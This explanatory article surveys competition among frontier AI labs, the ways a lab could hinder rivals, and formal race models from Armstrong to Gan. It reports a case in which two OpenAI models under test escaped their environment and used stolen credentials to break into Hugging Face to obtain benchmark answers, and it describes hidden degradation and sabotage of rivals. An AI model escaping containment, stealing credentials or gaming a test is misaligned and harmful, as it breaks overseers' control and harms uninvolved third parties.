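# Racing between AI labs and the use of AI models against rival labs

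## What the race between AI labs is and how a model could be used against a rival

The race between AI labs is the competition among the few companies that build the most capable AI models, each trying to reach the next level of ability before the others. Critics and many of the companies' own staff say this competition makes labs spend less time making their models safe. A related worry is that a lab with a very capable model, if it thinks only one company can win, has a reason to keep the model from its competitors or even use it against them.

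A race is a competition in which arriving first brings a much larger reward than arriving later, so competitors give up other things, including safety work, to go faster. Two supermarkets compete without racing in this sense, because the second to open in a town can still attract customers.

### The labs and what they compete for

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that the five frontier labs with the most computing power are American. It measures computing power as the number of Nvidia H100 chips, a common AI processor, that would do the same work.

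| Lab | Owner | Models | Computing power used, December 2025 (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | independent | GPT | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) |
| Google DeepMind | Google | Gemini | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) |
| Anthropic | independent | Claude | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta | Muse | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | SpaceX | Grok | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) |

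Besides labs that qualify by their chips, the definition in Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers labs with fewer resources whose models compete worldwide, including the leading Chinese labs. Epoch AI found that since 2023 Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, and never by less than four.

Murgia's *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* describes OpenAI and Anthropic as open competitors for talent, public favour, technical supremacy and sales, and lately for stock-market listings. Competition for staff is fierce because so few people have the experience the labs need. According to 이's *저커버그가 직접 뛰었다… 애플·오픈AI 핵심인재 끌어모은 메타*, a specialist recruiter estimated that only 1,000 people worldwide, or 2,000 at most, can build and deploy a large general-purpose model. Meta reportedly offered one of them,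 the head of Apple's model team, more than $200 million over several years. At OpenAI's British subsidiary, pay, shares and pensions averaged about £2.3 million per employee in 2025, more than double the year before, according to company accounts summarised in Xataka's *OpenAI ha tenido que hacer públicos sus salarios de Reino Unido*.

Computing power costs even more. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on it and related infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the figure for all of 2023 at $433 million. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing power, and some of their suppliers are rivals. Google is one of Anthropic's two main suppliers, Epoch AI notes, and SpaceX rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google.

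Investors and customers follow benchmarks, the standard tests labs use to compare their models. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* compared its scores with those of OpenAI and Google and treated the result as a boost for Anthropic's stock listing, due that month. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta together released twelve models in the six weeks to 18 November, according to *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) in the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala.

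### How large a lead is, and why it might pay

A lead is how far the first lab is ahead of the next, in capability or in months. It is usually small. The Epoch Capabilities Index merges many benchmarks into one scale. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index after its release in September 2026, while Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 164 and OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has been rising by 14 points a year, so Astra's two-point lead over Fable 5.1 equals about seven weeks of progress.

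That conversion is rough. Epoch AI also found that in early 2026 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were eight points and four months behind the best closed ones. At 14 points a year, an eight-point gap would be about seven months. Who leads also depends on the test. In Lee's figures, Fable 5.1 is ahead of Astra in software engineering. In November, Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a different index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Later that month, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own benchmark in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*.

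*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on the dangers of AI, gives the standard explanation for why labs would race so hard for a seven-week lead: the first to reach a key capability captures market share, attracts the best people and data, and sets the industry's standards. A more recent explanation is that models now do part of the work of building their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The lab with the best model would then have better research labour as well as a better product, so being ahead could itself widen its lead. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that this process had begun across the industry. The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower or shut out all rivals for good, though people disagree about whether AI could give anyone that.

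The market record so far favours the doubters. Newsbeast's *Το ατελείωτο «Game of Thrones» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* reports that between autumn 2025 and April 2026 the lead passed from OpenAI to Google to Anthropic, before OpenAI retook several top benchmark places. Corporate customers responded by avoiding long commitments to any one model. Mint's *The next AI race won't be about the smartest model* argues that the smartest model may not win the market, because the labs can easily copy each other's abilities. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* notes that no lab has defined winning, which could mean a top benchmark score, revenue or a place inside other firms' software. The rewards of leading have been real but brief, so the case for calling this a race in the strict sense rests mostly on the expectation that some later lead will last.

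### Why safety work costs time, and who pays when a lab skips it

Much safety work happens between the end of training and release. Staff test what dangerous things the model can do, try to break its safeguards, check whether it pursues the aims its developers intended, and then fix the problems they find. This work is governed by the lab's safety framework, its published rules on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a specified level of danger. The lab reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards in a system card, which it publishes with the model.

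All of this takes weeks, during which the lab could be selling the model. If a lab is two points ahead of a rival on the Epoch index and spends seven weeks on tests the rival skips, the rival will have caught up by the time the lab releases its model. Some of the work takes longer. Amodei thinks the risk of disaster would be greatly reduced if labs had an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability and used it for research on controlling them.

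The lab that saves the time keeps the revenue, while other people bear part of the harm. In a case from July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that two models under test had broken out of their closed environment, reached the internet and used stolen credentials to enter the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were trying to get the answers to the cybersecurity benchmark that OpenAI was running on them. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests. OpenAI paused some of its own model development, but Hugging Face had to deal with the break-in even though it had no part in the test.

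Grey and Segerie describe how cuts in testing spread between labs. When one lab cuts its testing, its expected position improves and the others' worsen, so they cut theirs to catch up. The labs end up in roughly the same positions as before, but all of them test less than they would like. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither defected. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to a July 2026 letter from more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies. The letter asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing AI development, and said that "intense competitive pressure" keeps any company from slowing down alone.

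AI labs that say they cannot stop unless everyone does are well placed to know, but they also have an interest in the claim because it excuses carrying on. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Alex Bores, a New York legislator, made the related complaint that technology companies often say one thing in public and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. He said OpenAI had worked against state proposals for compulsory outside audits.

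Competition also doesn't always lower safety. Grey and Segerie point out that drug companies compete hard to get to market quickly but seldom lower their safety standards to do so, because regulators require trials before approval and courts make companies pay heavily for injuries. They judged in 2025 that AI largely lacked such checks. The US government has since intervened, and in 2026 Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls. But Nolan describes the policy as having few rules and little transparency.

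Amodei argues that competition can also improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asks new recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and that those companies become interested in the practice once a few recruits have done so. He is not a neutral source, but he concedes that the race to the bottom is also real and that a careful lab at the front still speeds up the whole field.

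### Six ways to act against a rival

Labs sell access to their models, and other labs are among the possible buyers. That gives the seller several ways to hold a competitor back, listed from mildest to most severe:

1. Contract terms. The lab sells access but forbids customers to use the model to build a competing one.
2. Refused access. The lab declines to sell to a rival or closes its account.
3. Visible limits. The rival keeps its account, but the model refuses certain requests or the lab's system passes them to a weaker model, and the user learns that this has happened.
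4. Hidden limits. The lab makes the answers to certain requests worse and does not tell the user who asked.
5. Spoiled outputs. The lab alters what its model produces so that anyone who trains on it gets a worse model. The target is distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another so that it takes on some of the other's abilities.
6. Interference. The lab uses its model to break into a rival's systems, steal from them, or corrupt the rival's data, code or experiments.

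The ranking is based on how deceptive and intrusive each act is. Ranking by financial loss would give a different order, because a start-up whose product runs on one lab's model could lose everything if its account were closed and very little from a hidden limit. But a firm that faces a contract term, a closed account or a visible limit knows about the restriction and can buy elsewhere, while a firm under a hidden limit keeps relying on bad answers. Spoiled outputs damage the rival's own product, and interference can affect a rival that has bought nothing from the lab.

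A lab may refuse a request because the answer would help a competitor, help someone build a weapon, or speed up self-improving AI, and these refusals look alike from outside. Labs also lose business when rivals copy their models. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's call for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations".

Hidden limits also harm people who are not rivals. A university researcher whose request resembles a competitor's gets the same degraded answer, and an outside tester ends up measuring a model that ordinary users never see. In June 2026, Anthropic apologised for a hidden limit on suspected frontier-model work and replaced it with a visible one. Towards AI's *Claude Fable 5 Arrived, Then the US Government Took It Offline* later raised the problem for testers.

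### When nobody gave the order

Each of the six acts is a decision by someone at a lab, who writes the term, closes the account or gives the instruction. A model can also do damage that nobody asked for, as in the Hugging Face break-in. Amodei describes the models as attacking targets that they "were not asked to attack" and that had nothing to do with the task. Hugging Face was not competing with OpenAI to build the best model, and the models broke in to get test answers, not to increase their maker's market share. The case shows that models had some of the skills that interference would require, but it isn't evidence that a lab would choose to use them that way.

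Evidence that a lab decided to use a model against a rival could come from contracts, policies, internal messages or the design of its safeguards, while showing that a model acted on its own requires logs of what it did and tests that vary its instructions. Some cases would fall in between. A developer might tell an agent to keep the company ahead without specifying how, training might unintentionally make a model favour its developer, or staff might notice a model acting against a rival and let it continue. In such cases, it matters what the developer knew and when.

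### Two claims that need separate evidence

Competition between AI labs can lower safety without giving them a motive to attack one another, though people often confuse the two effects. It is enough for lower safety that labs benefit from moving faster and that safety work takes time. A lab has a motive to attack only if it would benefit from a rival's setback. Acting on that motive makes sense only if the lab has the means and expects to gain more than it would lose through retaliation, lawsuits and departing customers. That last condition is hard to meet in an industry where Google earns money from Anthropic's growth.

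A lab that had shut out its rivals would no longer need to race and could take as long as it liked over safety. Someone might offer this as one reason for shutting them out.

Distrust links the two claims. A former Anthropic researcher told Murgia that one force behind the race was "fear that the next guy will do it even worse". Someone with that fear has a reason both to get there first and to slow the next guy down. But evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other. The employees' letter supports the view that labs feel unable to slow down alone, but it has no bearing on whether any of them would sabotage a competitor.

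The evidence on both claims comes from mathematical models, experiments and simulation games, the labs' written rules, their observed conduct, reports of cases and tests of AI models. A mathematical model shows what follows from its assumptions, and an experiment shows how its participants behaved in an artificial setting. Rules and cases are more direct evidence about real labs, but rules show what a lab promised, and the motive in a case is usually unclear.

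## Mathematical models of a race in which speed costs safety

Most later work on AI races builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and any team can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The main result is a formula for how careful the leading team can be without losing its lead, which takes only a few lines of algebra to derive.

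### How a lead buys safety

Each team has a capability c, meaning how good it is at building AI, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's safety matters, because the model stops once someone has won.

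A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds safely, where e is the level of enmity. If e = 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, while if e = 1, a rival's safe success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Now suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the nearest follower by D. Capability and safety are on the same scale, so D = 0.2 means that the leader can be 0.2 safer than the follower and still tie with it. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower has two options:

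- It can let the leader win. The leader's AI works with probability s, and the follower then gets 1 − e, so this is worth (1 − e)s.
- It can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. It then wins, but its AI works only with that probability, so this is worth about s − D.

The follower holds back as long as (1 − e)s is at least s − D, which rearranges to s ≤ D/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race, so it chooses s = D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1. For a lead of 0.2 this gives:

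| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Follower's payoff if it holds back | Follower's payoff if it overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns match because the leader goes right up to the point where the follower would start to gain from overtaking.

The follower never wins in this version of the model, but the leader still cuts its precautions because the follower might otherwise win. The derivation uses the follower's enmity but not the leader's. Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same e, but if e differed between teams, a leader that wished its rivals well would still have to cut safety when the follower did not share that goodwill. A leader could also make itself safer by widening D, either by speeding up or by slowing the follower, though the model doesn't include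 slowing the follower.

Real leads can't be put into this formula because nobody has measured how many weeks a given cut in safety saves. Without that figure, the seven weeks by which one lab recently led another on a capability index can't be converted into D.

### More teams and more knowledge usually make it worse

To find the overall danger, Armstrong and colleagues drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a ceiling, µ. A team can add at most 1 to its score by dropping all its precautions, so µ measures how much capability matters compared with carelessness. When µ is large, a weak team rarely catches a strong one by being careless. When µ is close to 0, the teams have nearly equal capability, and the only Nash equilibrium (a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice) is for every team to drop all precautions.

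They then compared three cases. In one, no team knows any capability, including its own. In another, each team knows only its own. In the last, everyone knows everything, as in the derivation above. With µ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
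| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams add danger here because they narrow the gap between the two most capable teams. When all capabilities are public, that gap averages a third of µ with two teams and a sixth of µ with five.

More surprisingly, teams are less safe overall when they know where they stand in the race. A team that doesn't know has to choose one level of safety for both close and easy races. A team that can see a rival right behind it cuts safety a lot, and the safety it adds in easy races doesn't make up for this, partly because a team can't be more than completely safe, however large its lead.

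Neither pattern holds everywhere. When teams know only their own capability, only the weak ones take risks, and adding teams makes the winner less likely to be weak. Extra teams therefore reduce the danger if skill matters a lot. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1%. Public knowledge can also be safer than private knowledge when skill matters little and enmity is low. With two teams, µ = 0.5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% with public knowledge and 78% with private knowledge.

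Ignorance is always the safest of the three cases. Armstrong and colleagues didn't argue for secrecy in general, because it also makes it harder for teams to trust each other. They thought trust could lower enmity, as could sharing discoveries, agreeing on aims and merging projects.

### Lowering enmity with a windfall clause

In the formula, enmity is how much better it is for a team to win than to see a rival win safely, and a contract can change that difference. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020 that AI developers sign a windfall clause, a promise to give away a large share of any extremely large profits from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) added the clause to the Armstrong model.

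Let t be the share of the prize that the winner gives away, and let d measure how little the firms value the causes that receive it, from 0 (giving is as good as keeping the money) to 1 (giving is as bad as a disaster). The clause multiplies enmity by (1 − t)/(1 − td). If the winner gives away half and d is 0.4, enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.31, and a leader that is 0.2 ahead raises its safety from 0.4 to 0.64.

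Both firms gain from the clause. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.51 even though it gives away half its winnings, because it is much more likely to have winnings at all. The follower's rises from 0.2 to 0.35. If the firms think giving the money to these causes is as bad as a disaster (d = 1), the clause doesn't make the race any safer, and they just lose the money they give away.

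Bova and colleagues found that firms gain most from signing the clause when the race is most dangerous, and that they seldom want to withdraw after learning one another's capabilities. The clause takes effect only once every competitor has joined, to stop firms from waiting for others to sign.

The clause's main weakness is enforcement. A company would have to hand over a fortune just after building the most powerful technology in the world, and O'Keefe and colleagues had already noted that such a company might be able to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

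### When labs might cooperate anyway

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, described safety in a race more broadly as a collective action problem, a category that includes the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation here means only that companies maintain an acceptable level of safety work. They can still compete over everything else.

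Their account comes down to one inequality. Suppose a lab thinks there is a probability p that its rival will be careful. Let A be its payoff if both are careful, B if it alone is careful, C if it alone is careless, and D if neither is careful. It should be careful when

pA + (1 − p)B > pC + (1 − p)D.

Each term points to something that makes cooperation more likely:

- the lab trusts its rival more (higher p)
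- both gain more from being careful together (higher A)
- a lab loses less if it turns out to be the only careful one (higher B)
- a lab gains less by exploiting a careful rival (lower C)
- both lose more if neither is careful (lower D)

Suppose a lab gets 3 points if both labs are careful (A), 0 if only it is careful (B), 4 if only its rival is careful (C) and 1 if neither is (D). This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust doesn't help, because a lab does one point better by being careless whatever its rival does. Now suppose customers avoid a lab that is less careful than its rival, so that C falls from 4 to 2. The lab should then be careful if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful. If someone also compensates a lab that is careful when its rival is not, raising B from 0 to 0.5, that threshold falls to one third. Trust and incentives can therefore partly replace each other,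 but only once the incentives have shifted far enough for trust to make a difference.

In most industries, customers, courts and regulators push companies to make their products safe. Askell and colleagues, and later Grey and Segerie, thought these checks were weaker in AI. Buyers can't easily judge how safe a model is, and a disaster could cost more than any company or insurer could pay.

They were more hopeful about repeated dealings, since a lab that expects to meet the same rivals again has a reason to build trust and avoid retaliation. But trust can be lost as easily as it is built, and two front-runners that are very close have more to gain from betraying each other. Industry rules also seem to work better when the state backs them. The American nuclear industry's own inspection body has a better reputation than the chemical industry's voluntary programme, possibly because a government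 regulator monitors it and can impose penalties.

Askell and colleagues also questioned whether AI labs are in this kind of race. Companies that arrive late can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and in some markets they do better than the pioneer. The competition may also be a continuing effort to stay ahead, with no finish line. They presented their argument as an analysis of the more pessimistic cases, in which being first is worth at least a moderate amount.

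### A race in which players copy whoever is winning

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* calculate their best move. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead models a population of 100 players who race in pairs and tend to copy players who have been doing better.

A race takes W rounds of development. In each round, a safe player pays a cost and moves forward one step, while an unsafe player pays nothing and moves v steps (v > 1). Both earn a small income each round from the products they have so far, in proportion to their speed. The first to finish wins a much larger prize, which they split if they finish together.

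Unsafe play carries two risks. In any round, the other players may find out, and the unsafe player then earns nothing from that round. The player may also suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has gained. The probability of a setback is p for a player who is always unsafe and proportionally lower for one who is unsafe some of the time.

Players follow one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or safe in the first round and then whatever the opponent did last.

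When the finish is close, the prize is much larger than the income from each round, so only v and p matter. Two safe players get half the prize each. Two unsafe players also get half each, but they get it v times sooner, which the model counts as v times as good, and they keep it with probability 1 − p. So a safe pair does better than an unsafe pair when p is greater than 1 − 1/v.

That doesn't mean safety will spread, because an unsafe player takes the whole prize from a safe one. Against one safe and one unsafe opponent, a safe player collects half a prize in total. An unsafe player collects one and a half, multiplied by v for speed and by 1 − p for the risk. Safe play therefore spreads only when p is greater than 1 − 1/(3v). If cutting corners makes a player 1.5 times as fast, the results are:

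| Chance of a setback | Better for both players | What spreads |
|---|---|---|
| below 33% | unsafe | unsafe |
| 33% to 78% | safe | unsafe |
| above 78% | safe | safe |

The middle row is the race to the bottom. Han and colleagues argue that regulation helps only there, because above 78% players are careful without it, and below 33% it would make them worse off. That last point depends on whose welfare counts, since the model averages the players' payoffs and ignores harm to anyone else. With more players, the middle zone widens and the zone in which safety spreads by itself disappears, because a single unsafe player is enough to win.

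The result changes when the finish is far away. The income from each round then matters more than the prize, so the threat of losing it by being found out deters unsafe play, and the safe strategies take over unless both risks are low. The mismatch can also reverse, with players staying safe in some cases where they would all have earned more by taking risks. When the finish is close, detection makes almost no difference, and even a penalty that lasts for the rest of the race doesn't help. Researchers have since had people play a race of this type, as in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026).

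### Whether two rivals are worse than ten

The models so far suggest that more competitors usually mean more danger. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reached the opposite conclusion by assuming a different cause of disaster.

In this model, from an economist at Vanderbilt University, each player chooses how tightly to restrict its own technology, and every player's technology ends up in use. Less restricted technology is stronger, so it is more likely to win. But if any player loosens its restrictions past an unknown threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe, so the danger depends only on the player with the loosest restrictions.

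A player who is stricter about safety than the loosest player therefore gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer. So in equilibrium all players are equally loose. The player who most wants to win sets the level, and the others match it however much they fear the catastrophe.

Polborn considers a case in which a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as winning would be good. The risk that two players accept then depends on how much a player gains by loosening restrictions slightly. If loosening them by 1% improves a player's odds against the rival by about 3%, the players accept a 7% chance of catastrophe. If it improves those odds by about 35%, they accept a 42% chance.

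Adding players lowers both figures, to 3% and 21% with ten players. The catastrophe is equally bad for each player however many there are, but with more players, a slightly stronger technology is less likely to decide whether a player wins.

A year later, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) found that more firms do make the race more dangerous. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed. Beyond a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects to lose more than it gains from AGI (AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work).

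Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that drops out of the race still suffers any catastrophe the others cause, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. Tan's *The Suicide Region* models why the United States and China are speeding up their investment in AI while acknowledging that the technology could be catastrophic.

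The number of firms also changes the effects of other policies. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI. With few firms, it can also lower the danger, since they spend part of the extra resources on safety, but above the critical number of firms it increases the danger. Limits on computing power could therefore increase the danger in an industry with few firms.

The models don't settle whether five frontier labs are safer than two. The answer depends on what a lab gives up to go faster, whether the danger comes from the winner or from the most careless lab, and how much a small lead is worth, none of which is obvious for AI.

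### When the danger itself slows labs down

Armstrong's teams choose only once, but real labs can watch each other and react. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked whether being able to do this would let two profit-seeking firms slow down without government help.

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (the maximum). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a steady rate g that neither firm controls. There is no danger unless the more advanced firm exceeds the threshold. A disaster can then strike at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. A pause doesn't remove the danger immediately, because a model that has passed the threshold stays dangerous until safety catches up.

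A firm's profits grow with its own capability, at a rate α, and shrink with its rival's, at a smaller rate β. What happens depends on how the danger from racing compares with two quantities:

- (1 − g)(α − β) is the extra growth in profits that both firms get by racing together instead of keeping pace with safety. If the danger is below this, both prefer to race, and lasting restraint is impossible.
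- (1 − g)α is what one firm gives up by slowing down while its rival doesn't. If the danger is above this, a leader gains by slowing for a while even against a rival that never slows, so all-out racing can't last.

In between, racing and restraint are both equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. In one example, two level firms each earn 0.40 per unit of initial profit if both keep pace with safety and about 0.34 if both race, so both prefer restraint. But a leader that slows against a rival that always races ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start, so it races too.

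These firms are more careful when the danger is greater, when safety research is faster, and when they are more patient. The effect of danger is encouraging only if firms judge it correctly, because a firm that underestimates the danger will act as if it were in the region where racing is the only option.

Fudenberg and Koh then let firms hide their progress. A firm keeps a new model internal for a fixed time before deploying it, and its rival cannot see the model until then. In the middle region, where restraint depends on each firm's fear of setting off a race, restraint survives only if the delay is short, because a long delay lets a firm build a large lead before its rival finds out. If the danger is high enough, restraint can survive any delay, although two firms may still race if each expects the other to.

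This is close to the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues found about knowing a rival's progress. In their model, teams make a single choice, so learning that a rival is close can only affect how much safety they cut. In the later model, firms can respond to each other, and each holds back because it would notice if the other stopped doing so. Labs release new models every few months and react to each other's releases, so the later result seems more relevant to them. Armstrong's result would matter more in a final sprint that ended before anyone could respond.

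### Putting numbers on the race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to determine how much competition speeds up AI labs, and why. The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, from an AI that can automate machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

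In one model, a catastrophe at any lab destroys the future value of all of them. Otherwise, each lab keeps the value of its business and may win a prize for commercial leadership. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning the prize. A lab that is a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins it 55% of the time.

| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
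|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs, common rule that may delay arrival by up to a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three labs, prize unrelated to speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs, common rule without a time limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule is the research share that would be best for the labs as a group. It may not be best for the public, because the calculation leaves out the public's losses.

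Gan explains the gap by looking at what it takes for a lab to accept one more month of delay. Delay is worthwhile because it gives safety research time to accumulate. Under a common rule, the labs accept another month if it lowers the cumulative danger by at least 0.25 percentage points, which is simply the cost of waiting for money. A racing lab demands 8.3 points. In symbols, its hurdle is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much a head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs, the 8.3 points break down as follows:

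- 0.25 for the cost of waiting, as before
- 0.5 because a lab that speeds up endangers all three businesses but counts only its own
- 7.5 for the contest, since a month's delay also gives away some of its chance at the prize

Gan shows that the share of the added risk attributed to the contest depends on whether the contest is removed before or after each lab is made to count the harm to the others. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction achieved under the common rule. Making each lab count the harm to the others first lowers it to 33%, which leaves only 39% of the reduction for the contest. The average of the two shares is 65%. Neither cause has a fixed share because their effects multiply each other.

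The numbers also depend on the assumption that racing at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. That figure is a judgement from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the chance is 25% instead, the contest's average share falls to 44%, and counting only one's own losses becomes the larger cause.

The model is also somewhat circular, because Gan assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research and then chose the value of a head start that would make them do so. The other two parts of the hurdle come to only 0.75 points, so the contest had to account for the rest. If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, no value produces that split, because labs would race harder than assumed even without a prize. Surveys of AI researchers give median risk estimates of 5% to 10%. Gan argues that these should be lower than the model's figure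 because they don't assume a full-speed takeoff.

The results on policy depend less on the exact figures. If one of the three labs slows to the level set by the common rule, its rivals slow only from 50% to 35%, and the industry gets about a quarter of the safety it would get if all three slowed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that rivals slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution. But in Gan's model, rivals can speed up if the prize is small compared with the rest of their business.

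Safety work alone doesn't stop the race. Raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% lowers the racing risk only from 75% to 54%, because labs cancel out part of the gain by racing faster. If the labs also follow a common rule on speed, the risk falls to 4%. By this reasoning, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety audits from September 2026, can lower the danger but won't slow the labs down.

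In Gan's ideal case, every lab would release its capability findings at once. No lab could then get ahead by hurrying, so all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In Armstrong's model, by contrast, teams with equal capabilities take no precautions, because they can still win by skipping them. Real releases are late and incomplete, and they reach foreign competitors, so labs that publish part of their work might end up closer to either case.

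### Which results depend on which assumptions

The models' most important assumption is a large prize for being first. In Gan's model, if the prize is a quarter of the industry's value instead of half, and a head start helps as much as before, labs put 8% of their computing power into capability research instead of 50%, and the risk falls from 75% to 49%. Halving the effect of a head start gives about the same result. In Han's model, moving the finish line far away is enough to make safe play spread. So far, the lead in the AI market keeps changing hands and customers switch, which looks more like these weaker races than like Armstrong's race with a single winner. But the worry was always about a later stage, and the models assume the size of the prize at that stage rather than predict it.

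Most of the models also assume a single disaster that hits every lab. This assumption gives the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model a reason to hold back, and Polborn's result on the number of players depends on it. But many real harms don't affect every lab. A model that helps someone commit fraud, or breaks into another company's servers, may do little harm to its developer and none to its rivals. Shared danger then gives labs no reason for restraint, so liability or regulation would have to provide one. Han and colleagues tested both kinds of setback and found that when the finish is close, it makes no difference whether a setback hits one player or all of them.

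Most of the models also assume that safety always comes at the expense of speed. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can't do safety research and can only wait for it. In the rest of these, any resources put into safety are taken away from the race. But some real safety work, such as getting a model to follow instructions reliably, also makes the model easier to sell, and a lab would do it with or without rivals. The models apply to safety measures that customers don't pay for, such as weeks of testing for rare dangers or a decision not to release. Askell and colleagues assume only that safety work adds less to speed than other uses of the same money, which is easier to believe.

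These models depend on values that nobody has measured for real labs, such as the enmity between OpenAI and Anthropic, how many weeks a given cut in testing saves, and how likely a catastrophe is at a given speed. Without these values, the formulas show at best the direction of an effect, and even the direction differs between models for the number of labs and for what labs know about each other.

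A model also can't show that the race caused a lab's actions. For example, a lab might shorten its safety tests a week after a competitor's release. Armstrong's formula would predict this if the competitor had closed the gap, and Han's model would predict it if other labs had benefited from cutting corners. But the lab may have shortened the tests only because it decided they weren't finding anything.

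## Whether only one lab can win

Most of the race models assume a large prize for being first. The usual argument that AI offers such a prize has four steps:

1. AI speeds up AI research, so the lab with the best model improves fastest.
2. A small lead therefore grows into a large one.
3. A large enough lead becomes a decisive strategic advantage.
4. Second place is then worth little, however close the race was.

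### Bostrom's version and its use by lab founders

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about what might happen once machines far surpass human intelligence. He defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources big enough for complete world domination.

According to Bostrom, whether one project could get that far ahead depends on how long its lead is over the second project and how long AI takes to go from roughly human level to far above it. If the rise takes days or weeks, a project with a lead of a few months will finish before its rival starts. If it takes decades, several projects will probably be rising at once. Bostrom thought a rise over months or a few years could lead to either outcome.

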